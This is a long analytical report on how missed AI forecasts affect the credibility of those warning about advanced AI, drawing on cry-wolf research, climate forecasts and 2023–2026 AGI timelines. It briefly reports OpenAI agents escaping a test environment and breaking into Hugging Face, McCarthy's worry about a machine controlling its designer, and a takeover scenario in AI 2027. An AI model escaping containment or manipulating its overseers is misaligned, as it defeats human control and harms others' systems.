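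In 1973 McCarthy noted that a machine built to make its designer press a reward button might find it easier to control the designer than to please him. He thought that building self-improving systems without understanding them could be dangerous, but that the efforts of the time were too primitive to do harm.

That judgement is probably the simplest explanation for the decades of neglect. Good's argument begins with a machine that matches people at designing machines, and researchers whose programs struggled with toy blocks could not test it. Sponsors paid for working programs. People who worried about computers also had more immediate problems to study, from Weizenbaum's concerns in the 1970s to bias and surveillance in the 2010s. These reasons would have applied even if nobody had predicted a date.

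Later critics who dismissed the argument usually gave reasons other than the record of forecasts. Toner recalls opponents who said there was no evidence that AI would become very advanced within about thirty years, and some who called the subject "science fiction". In *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a collection of remarks from Müller and Bostrom's respondents, the British computer scientist Stephen Muggleton attributes the fear of AI largely to "sales of books and films". Memories of failed predictions may well have strengthened these critics' doubts, but none of them cited Good's dates.

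By 2013 many experts accepted the core of Good's argument when asked. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists, and asked how likely it was that machines would then greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median highly cited author said 5 per cent within two years and 50 per cent within thirty. The median respondent from the AGI conferences said 15 and 90 per cent. The two groups disagreed more about the speed of an intelligence explosion than about whether something like it could happen.

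Since then, employees of the companies that build AI have joined the argument. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that automated AI research could speed up progress until nobody can understand or control the results. They cite a reason that nobody at Villa Serbelloni had, which is that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating the research. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

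## Experiments and field studies on false alarms and credibility

Psychologists can test how false alarms affect credibility by giving some people more of them than others and comparing how they respond to the next warning. Researchers call it the cry-wolf effect when earlier false alarms make people respond less. Most of the research is about bad weather, and it suggests that false alarms can reduce trust in a forecaster, though less reliably than the fable implies. No experiment can show whether funders would have kept more faith in AI if its founders had not attached dates to their predictions in the 1950s.

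### False alarms in the laboratory

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz ran the best-known early experiments in the 1970s. He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again. The cancellation usually made them less afraid of the next threat. In one version, the warning had three stages and volunteers had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first stage began. Breznitz measured fear and protective behaviour separately, because someone who is less frightened by a warning may still act on it.

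LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, studied people who repeatedly decided whether to follow advice. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the details. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 per cent. Each night a computerised aid advised the students, recommending salting to some at a 10 per cent chance of freezing and to others only at 20, 30 or 40 per cent. Some students also saw the probability itself. LeClerc recruited 388 students and analysed 354, leaving out those who seemed not to take the task seriously or who salted every night.

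| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salting | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Freezing nights it missed (of 18) | Trust, advice only (1 to 6) | Trust, advice and probability (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

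With the two groups combined, trust rose from 2.33 at the highest false-alarm rate to 2.76 at the lowest, a moderate cry-wolf effect of a little under half a standard deviation. Students were no more likely to follow the advice that produced the fewest false alarms, probably because it also missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. A forecaster who waits until a warning is nearly certain will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real events.

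Showing students the probability helped more than slightly reducing false alarms. Among students who saw only the aid's advice, LeClerc found no significant difference in trust, compliance or decision quality between those whose aid used the 20 per cent threshold and those whose aid used 30 per cent. But among students with the 20 per cent aid, those who also saw the probability followed the advice more often. Their decisions had an average expected cost of $991 a night, compared with about $1,050 for those who saw only the advice. Following the aid exactly would have cost $920, so showing the probability eliminated nearly half the excess cost.

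In an earlier experiment by LeClerc with the same task, students who started with a run of poor forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved. If this also happens outside the laboratory, an early miss could count against a source's later, better forecasts. In the same experiment, when the chance of freezing was about 17 to 23 per cent, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature, even though salting was the better choice. An advocate who gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving by some date may likewise keep people's trust but fail to get them to prepare.

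The students learned the result of each decision at once and had dozens of chances to adjust, whereas someone who heard Simon's chess forecast in 1957 had to wait ten years for a single result. LeClerc also measured trust in the aid, and the students had no reason to doubt that roads can freeze, however often the aid was wrong.

### Tornadoes and hurricanes

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Americans have not stopped listening to the warnings, but some evidence suggests that the false alarms lead to more deaths. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the country with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed), controlling for other differences such as the strength of the tornado. A false-alarm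 ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed 804 people in counties that had recently had tornado warnings, reaching them within a month of the event. They asked what people did when they heard the warning, which casualty figures do not show. They estimated that if a county's false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a resident took any protective action were about 18 per cent lower. They urged significant caution about this result, which they believed was the first direct evidence of its kind.

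For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 people in twelve south-eastern states in 2016 and matched the answers to five years of county records. Neither the false-alarm ratio in a person's county nor the number of warnings predicted whether that person had taken protective action. Within the study's margin of error, a ten-point rise in the ratio could lower the odds of acting by at most about 6 per cent, a third of what Trainor and colleagues estimated. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies.

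Part of the explanation may be that hardly anyone knows how often the warnings in their area are false. Neither survey found that people's estimates tracked their county's real ratio after controlling for other factors. Lim and colleagues' respondents guessed 39 per cent on average, when the true figure was about 87 per cent. If people do not notice how often warnings fail, it is hard to see how those failures could reduce their trust. Places with many false alarms may instead be more dangerous for other reasons, such as having storms that are harder to detect and harder for residents to see coming. That could produce the pattern in the casualty figures without any cry-wolf effect.

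False alarm rates also varied little in the south-eastern survey. About 30 per cent of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been a false alarm, and most of the rest lived in counties with rates almost as high. When nearly all warnings are false alarms, a few more may make no difference. Trainor and colleagues drew on a wider range of places, where an effect might be easier to see.

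Lim and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to have taken action. False alarms may make people more careful, or people who take shelter at every warning may have more wasted trips to remember. The survey questioned people only once and relied on their own reports, so it cannot separate these explanations.

When Lim and colleagues asked people how they would respond after a false tornado alarm, 58 per cent agreed that they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions. But 44 per cent agreed that they would be more critical of future warnings, and 55 per cent that they would look for more information before acting. The main emotions people reported were relief and gratitude. Most of the founders' missed dates, however, were promises of something useful, and an official who had paid for a translation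 machine had no reason to be relieved when it failed to arrive. Tornado studies may therefore understate the damage done by a broken promise, though they are a better guide to failed predictions of disaster.

People also differ over what counts as a false alarm. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41 per cent described a reasonable warning about something that then did not happen, and 35 per cent described a warning that nobody should have given. Some of the second group thought forecasters had lied to them. The definition people gave did not predict whether they acted on a warning.

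Studies of hurricanes show more clearly how a warning can lose credibility while the danger remains credible. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical coastal evacuations for Hurricane Bertha and then Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), Dow described interviews that she and Susan Cutter conducted with residents less than two weeks after Fran. The share who had left rose from 42 per cent for Bertha to 60 per cent for Fran, the stronger storm, and 76 per cent made the same choice both times. When interviewed, 21 per cent said they would not leave for another hurricane. Most of them had stayed at home for both storms, and only a few blamed the false alarms.

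The survey results were worse for officials than for their warnings. Between 15 and 18 per cent of residents named the Weather Channel as their most reliable source, compared with 6 to 8 per cent for the governor's office. Among those who said their next decision would depend on circumstances, fewer than 2 per cent mentioned orders from the governor or local officials. Dow concluded that official credibility had fallen significantly. That decline is harder to establish than the evacuation figures, because she and Cutter had no comparable survey from before Bertha. Residents were also increasingly getting storm tracks directly from television and the internet, and might have relied less on officials even if both hurricanes had struck.

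South Carolinians could doubt the governor and still believe in hurricanes because they could watch the storms for themselves. Repeated false alarms from a dam's siren had a similar result in Carnation, a town below the dam in Washington State. One resident told Nautilus that she no longer trusted the siren and would wait to find out whether an alarm was real, but she was still anxious enough to leave town every Wednesday.

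Most people who heard AI's founders had no independent source like the Weather Channel to check. They could not judge for themselves how close a thinking machine was, so they depended on the researchers to tell them both whether one was possible and when it would arrive. This is less true in 2026, when anyone can try a language model and form an opinion of what it can do.

### Confident speakers who turn out to be wrong

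Weather warnings usually come from an agency or a machine, but other experiments have looked at how people judge an individual who was confident but wrong. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues asked people to assess witnesses in imaginary trials. Confident witnesses started with an advantage. But a mistake did more damage if the witness had been confident about that particular point, which is roughly how people should adjust their trust. A less confident witness could end up seeming more credible.

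The penalty for being confident and wrong depends on listeners finding out about the error. In *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (2013), Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun showed people advisers who differed in confidence and accuracy. When people could see how accurate the advisers had been, they gave low ratings to those who were confident and wrong. When that information was missing or cost money, they followed confident advisers regardless of accuracy. They were also less interested in buying a confident adviser's accuracy record, although checking it would have been most useful in that case.

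Someone who confidently predicts AGI within ten years is in a similar position to those advisers. The confidence helps immediately, and the penalty comes only after ten years, if anyone remembers. A shorter timeline brings the penalty sooner, and someone who predicts AGI within three years will probably still be seeking the same audience's attention when the three years are up.

Later experiments by Tenney and other colleagues found that some overconfident people escape the penalty. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019), people who had expressed too much confidence in words lost their advantage once others saw their actual performance. Those who had expressed it only through their manner mostly kept their advantage, unless their confidence was clearly tied to a claim that could be shown to be false. A forecast with a date is such a claim, so a promoter who sounds certain that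 machines will think, but never says when, may avoid the penalty for decades.

These experiments support stating uncertainty about the date, although they last minutes and involve small mistakes. They also provide little evidence about whether people stop believing in what the speaker described. A juror who stops trusting a witness may become less sure who committed the crime, but has no reason to doubt that a crime occurred.

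### Climate forecasts that expired

Forecasts of climate catastrophe are closer to forecasts of AGI. Both concern an enormous, unprecedented event, often come with a date, and rest on a more general claim that can be true even if the date is wrong. In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 climate catastrophe forecasts made since 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 had expired without coming true.

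About 43 per cent of the forecasts mentioned no uncertainty about the date. Scientists mentioned it in 81 per cent of theirs, and other people in fewer than half. Forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online, so the public was more likely to come across those that didn't. Forecasts made before 2000 put the catastrophe an average of 22 years away, and those made since put it an average of 21 years away.

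Rode and Fischbeck inferred from this that repeated failures could lead people to dismiss later forecasts and could unfairly discredit the science behind them. A forecaster might be right that the sea will rise but wrong that it will drown a certain city by a certain year, because people build defences or move. If the forecaster presents the two claims as one prediction, the city's survival will seem to be evidence that the sea isn't rising. Dostert's forecast also combined two claims in this way.

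Their inference is plausible, but they did not test it. They counted forecasts and search results, but did not ask people whether an expired date had changed their minds about the climate. The perfect record of failure is also weaker evidence against such forecasts than it seems because, as they point out, people can observe apocalyptic forecasts only when they fail. Nobody would be left to record one that came true.

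One missed date shows how much a forecast can change as people repeat it. In his Nobel lecture in December 2007, Al Gore said the Arctic's summer sea ice could disappear in as little as seven years, according to a study that US Navy researchers were about to present. The summer ice has not disappeared, and critics have cited the remark ever since. RealClimate (2025), a blog by climate scientists, called the remark truthful reporting of the research. The forecast came from Wieslaw Maslowski, who ran one of the most detailed ice models of the time. He got the date by extending the model's past decline in ice volume in a straight line, not by running the model forward. Gore also cited another study, which put the loss at around 2030, and that date has not yet passed.

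The shorter estimate failed because of how one researcher had extended a trend, so its failure is hardly evidence about whether the ice is melting. Few members of the public could have known that. They heard a famous advocate give a date associated with the Navy, and later heard that it was wrong.

### Experiments on warnings about AI

Researchers have started to test how people respond to warnings about AI, mostly focusing on the content of the warnings. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three experiments with 10,800 people in total. Reading about catastrophic risks increased people's concern about those risks without reducing their concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments did not test how that concern would change if the catastrophe did not happen.

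For *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, a study in the Journal of Politics, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed Americans in 2024 and told some of them that AI would transform the economy by 2026, some by 2030 and some by 2060. Others saw no date. The forecasts made people slightly more worried about losing jobs to machines but had little effect on their support for policies to deal with it, and the nearer dates were not clearly more persuasive than the distant one. If a near date gains an advocate so little support, even a small loss of credibility later could outweigh it. An official who has to set a budget may respond differently from a general audience reading a short text about jobs.

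No published experiment appears to measure what people believe about AI after a stated date has passed. A follow-up with Menon and Zhang's participants could do this, since the earliest forecast date in their study passes at the end of this month. Interviewers could ask separately whether those who read the 2026 forecast now expect such a change later, think it less likely ever to happen, or trust forecasters less. Participants might well disagree about whether the forecast had failed, because it is harder to establish whether AI has transformed an economy than whether a tornado has touched down.

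In the meantime, the weather studies are the best substitute. People can weigh a tornado forecaster's three false alarms against a later correct warning. But AGI will arrive only once, so until then every predicted date that passes is a false alarm with no success to offset it. The nearest equivalent in the weather data is the south-eastern counties where every warning for five years was false. People there seem to have gone on taking shelter about as often as people elsewhere. But they had seen tornadoes on the news and knew that a town much like theirs could be hit at any time, whereas people who hear that AGI is coming have no example of it arriving elsewhere.

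## Short-timeline warnings about AI and their reception, 2023 to 2026

In August 2025 two White House advisers said that people who warned of imminent AGI had been wrong, although none of the best-known dates in those warnings had passed. Thirteen months later, senators on the left and right were treating the danger as urgent. So much else changed in those months that it is hard to tell what caused the shift, but the episode is the closest thing to a modern case of AI forecasters losing credibility and regaining some of it.

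### What the warnings said

The two best-known warnings of 2023 set no date for a catastrophe, so counting either as a failed prediction means adding a deadline it did not contain. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on technological risks, published an open letter whose signatories asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement whose signatories ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

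Someone could still understandably call the pause letter a false alarm. Its signatories wanted an immediate stop, the companies trained more powerful models anyway, and no catastrophe followed. Readers who took the letter as a prediction that the next models would be disastrous had a reason to trust the signatories less, although it contained no such prediction.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton had once thought general AI was decades away and now expected it sooner. He put the odds of a catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent, again without giving a deadline.

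The heads of the AI companies were more willing to give dates. By April 2025, those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, as Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) noted when introducing their own scenario in *AI 2027*. Anthropic also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, gave the company some credit for making a prediction but criticized it for being imprecise and for lacking intermediate predictions that could be checked along the way. Redwood thought the prediction unlikely to come true. The safety movement and the companies therefore did not share a single timetable, though an outsider might understandably have thought they did.

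*AI 2027* is a story, told a few months at a time, about a fictional company called OpenBrain. During 2027 the company goes from automating all its coding to building superintelligence. In one ending AI kills everyone by mid-2030, and in the other people slow down AI development and things go better. Important people read the scenario, including Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

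The title of AI 2027 is easy to misread. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it even odds, were later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5 per cent chance of arriving in 2025, 12 per cent in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027 and 15 per cent in 2028, and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2028, and there is a 63 per cent chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2027.

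When the AI 2027 scenario came out in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario. The authors had stressed their uncertainty from the start, but they added a note to the foreword about the most likely year and the medians only in November 2025, when the title had been circulating for seven months.

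### The reaction to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many people had expected a bigger advance. Within days David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the "Doomer narratives" were wrong. He argued that the leading models were reaching similar levels of performance, whereas the doomers had expected one model to improve itself and move far ahead of the rest. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the notion of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong".

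GPT-5 counted against some forecasts. A smaller step than expected is evidence of a slower trend, and anyone who had expected runaway self-improvement in 2025 looked mistaken. The forecasters were also moving their dates later, but only by a year or two, which is far from a disproof. Kokotajlo's median went from 2028 to the end of 2029 that month, and Lifland had already moved his from 2031 to 2033 in July, before the release.

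Sacks's point about bunching was a weak objection to *AI 2027* in particular, because Kokotajlo and colleagues had imagined OpenBrain's rivals only three to nine months behind it. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from the time, found that by the end of September 2025 essentially everything the scenario had predicted for August had happened. That is about five months of predicted progress in the six months after publication in early April, or 83 per cent of the predicted pace. It also acknowledged that these were the easiest predictions to verify. The scenario's opening months mostly describe unreliable AI assistants, so getting them right was little evidence for the superintelligence at the end.

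The table sets out what the prominent warnings and forecasts committed their authors to:

| Warning or forecast | Date attached | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | None for a catastrophe | No deadline to miss |
| Statement on extinction, May 2023 | None | No deadline to miss |
| Hinton, 2023: 10 to 20 per cent odds of catastrophe | None | No deadline to miss |
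| Heads of three AI companies: AGI within five years | About 2030 | Not yet due |
| Anthropic: powerful AI | Early 2027 | Due within months |
| *AI 2027*: superintelligence | 2027 as the most likely year | Not yet due, and progress somewhat behind the scenario |

None of these warnings had missed a deadline when Sacks and Krishnan wrote, none has missed one since, and half of them never can. The list leaves out lesser-known forecasters, some of whom have surely named dates that have passed.

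Krishnan disputed that AGI was "imminent," which is a claim about timing. Both advisers could argue against policies that assumed AGI would arrive soon without denying that it was possible.

### Revisions in both directions

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published unusually full records of their estimates. Here AGI means AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

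| When they gave the estimate | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In his 2021 forecast, Lifland discounted short timelines because he thought people drawn to AI safety were biased towards them. He may have been right about the bias, but he later had to bring his own median forward by nearly thirty years.

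Newspapers covered the revisions when the dates moved later. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the forecast for autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and that the new horizon for superintelligence was 2034. It added that the new forecast didn't include a guess for when AI might destroy humanity.

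The AI Futures Project objected to similar articles in the Guardian, the Independent and other papers, which had compared the old most likely year with a different kind of figure from the new model and had presented results based on Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's view. The project admitted that it had not displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. Compared median to median, Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later by about two and a half years since April 2025 and Lifland's by about three and a half. The common summary that Kokotajlo went from 2027 to 2030 also mixes two kinds of figure, because 2027 had stopped being his median before the scenario appeared.

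Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved their estimates back toward earlier dates in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which the AI Futures Project blog lists with the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Kokotajlo moved his median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They define that milestone as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their main reason for the change was that AI agents had improved at programming faster than they expected.

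By August 2026 Kokotajlo expected automated coding by November 2027, and a third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, expected it by January 2029. Lifland's median was January 2030, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also gives his 80 per cent range, which ran from June 2027 to October 2070. A newspaper that quoted only one end of that range could honestly have reported that he expected the milestone the following year, or that he did not expect it for decades.

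By then, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was November 2028, according to figures a reader quoted to the AI Futures Project. His estimate had returned to the year he gave when *AI 2027* came out, and anyone who dismissed him in January had done so when it was furthest in the future.

The forecasters also graded their scenario. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By August they put it at 70 to 90 per cent. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest predictive error. They had also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened as far as they knew. They now thought AI had been speeding up programmers less in early 2025 than they had assumed. The result depends on which measures they include,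 and they were grading their own work, although it was against their interest to find that their predictions were somewhat too early.

### Too early or too late

Most other forecasters underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and Todd thinks anyone who had read their "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have done pretty well.

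Some forecasts were far too low. In August 2025 Todd, who was more bullish than most, forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* projected revenue of only $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of around $65 billion.

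The median respondent to a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one carrying a million-dollar Millennium Prize, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, had predicted in July 2025 that something like this would happen soon, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had given it a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

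These results undermine the idea that people who expected fast progress in 2025 were raising a false alarm. They are much weaker evidence about AGI, because benchmarks and revenue are easier to forecast and score than the ability to do all intellectual work. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now. He had publicly argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he was partly judging his own side, though he reports his own errors in detail. His scoring does not test whether powerful AI would be dangerous.

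The company leaders' error may also matter more than it seems. Something promised in six months that takes 18 is only a year late, but it takes three times as long as promised. If a five-year forecast of AGI were wrong in the same proportion, AGI would arrive ten years late. Simon and Newell's chess forecast was off by a factor of four.

### From July to September 2026

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Employees of the leading companies then signed the letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. The same month Kokotajlo and five co-authors published a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making the companies more open and spreading power among more of them. Axios covered it as the work of the *AI 2027*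 team, who evidently still had access to the press after the January headlines.

The warning that reached the most people came in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. His post had more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg points out that better-known people had issued much the same warning to far smaller audiences. Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million.

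Politicians responded within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", while Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. On 29 September leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, an executive order issued that day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their term for AI in general, so the accord's name does not show that the administration had adopted short timelines. On 30 September Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee.

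People continued to call the warnings false alarms. One reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* said that most of the public had never heard of the Hugging Face break-in and that most of those who reacted to it dismissed it as hype, though he thought governments and company employees had taken it seriously. This was one person's impression, but the survey measure that the forecasters had chosen to track public attention had not risen either. Another reader told the AI Futures Project that by 2028 AI would probably have mastered every current benchmark without changing daily life, and people would still be calling plumbers to unclog their drains. In October, Todd still described overhype as the usual complaint about AI.

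### Other reasons for the change

Coxon's audience could mean that the public has forgiven advocates of short timelines for earlier alarms, which would be convenient for those advocates. It also has several other possible explanations, and they can all be true.

Lichtenberg stresses anger about data centres. In three separate polling and tracking efforts, American opinion of them moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. In a later survey, 77 per cent of respondents were worried about higher electricity prices. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter. Data centres were not yet a political issue when Hinton left Google. Someone who already resented the AI companies over an electricity bill had a reason to share Coxon's post without having any view about extinction.

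Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's safety teams, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Two other safety researchers at the company also supported Coxon's account. Support from colleagues who stayed is better evidence than one resignation, and it could persuade a listener who had stopped trusting outside forecasters.

Or the size of the audience may have been partly luck. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who described cascades in which a belief seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. If a few large accounts happened to share Coxon's post early, it could have reached 100 million views when an equally good post by Sharma did not. The view count for Coxon's post also includes people who thought it was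 nonsense.

The most important change was probably in AI itself. Between August 2025 and September 2026, AI became much better at programming and mathematics, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Because of those events, a senator could take the danger more seriously without thinking any better of the people who had predicted them. In terms of the earlier probability calculations, the senator's belief in the claim can recover even if trust in the speaker does not.

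People warning about AI could get a hearing in the Senate thirteen months after White House advisers had declared them wrong, so any damage the reaction to GPT-5 did to their credibility did not keep them out for long. Nobody can tell whether Congress would have listened sooner, or done more, without that reaction, because no published survey seems to have tracked trust in AI forecasters over the period.

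British AI took almost a decade to recover from Lighthill's report, and machine translation researchers remained embarrassed about their field for even longer. The short-timeline advocates recovered faster, but they had less to recover from. In 2025 no prominent deadline had passed, and the technology was improving quickly enough that they could answer critics with new results within months. In 1967, by contrast, the forecast for machine translation had expired and the translations were still poor.

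### The forecasts for 2027

The forecasters may soon actually miss a predicted date. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Roughly, this means a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

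The main cause was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI itself. The forecasters calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of so large an effect by November at less than 4 per cent. The forecasters published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

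Others who take the risk seriously thought this went too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and worried that people were starting to treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. Tadepalli had written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argued that they concern only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines usually doubt the next step, from superhuman AI research to superhuman ability at everything else. They think the need to collect data in other fields could delay it, and METR's estimate gives them no reason to change their minds.

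The forecasters gave a chance of between 35 and 65 per cent that 2028 would arrive without AI that surpasses top experts. If it does, and a sceptic had given that outcome 95 per cent, the result would favour the sceptic's forecast over theirs by a factor of only about 1.5 to 2.7. The public may judge the forecasters more harshly, partly because of how they presented the update. In January they complained about headlines that overstated their confidence, but they gave the November post the subtitle "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

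The project's forecasts are also conditional. Since August they have described what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, and the November update assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. But the forecasters are asking for such a slowdown. If they get one and 2027 passes without the predicted developments, they could fairly say that the forecast had not been tested, but anyone who remembered only the date would count it as another false alarm.

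## How advocates of short timelines can guard their credibility

If 2027 passes without AGI, some people who never predicted it by then would lose credibility too. In late 2025 the journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or campaign for AI safety, a project he introduces in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Toner told him she was worried about a "boy-who-cried-wolf moment", which would also hurt people who had never given a date. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, feared that if 2027 looks fairly normal, people will think the whole view has been refuted, including the claim that AI is dangerous.

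Listeners sometimes confuse one speaker's forecasts with another's. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for a British campaign against AI's everyday harms, Jones (2026) dismissed Coxon's warning partly by recalling that Bill Gates expected spam to disappear by 2006 and that Elon Musk once expected a man on Mars within ten years. Coxon had made neither forecast, and neither was about AI.

Even people close to the subject can get the wrong impression of what people with short timelines believe. A writer who posts as Valentine had belonged since 2011 to the community around LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI discuss it. In the comments on *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a reader said that most people they knew with reasonably short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 most likely. Valentine hadn't known this, having heard almost entirely from people worried about the next few years.

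The damage might be small if AI is still improving quickly in 2028, because few people would then call the warnings foolish. But many might if the improved products turn out to be useful and mostly harmless. Advocates can try to limit the damage in four main ways, which they can combine.

### Give probabilities and publish the revisions

Kokotajlo gives a probability for each date and revises the probabilities publicly. He and his colleagues made *AI 2027* quantitative because they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague, and they promised prizes for the best rival scenarios. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 predictions, they thought being quantitative had helped, because the score gave them another way to estimate when AGI will come.

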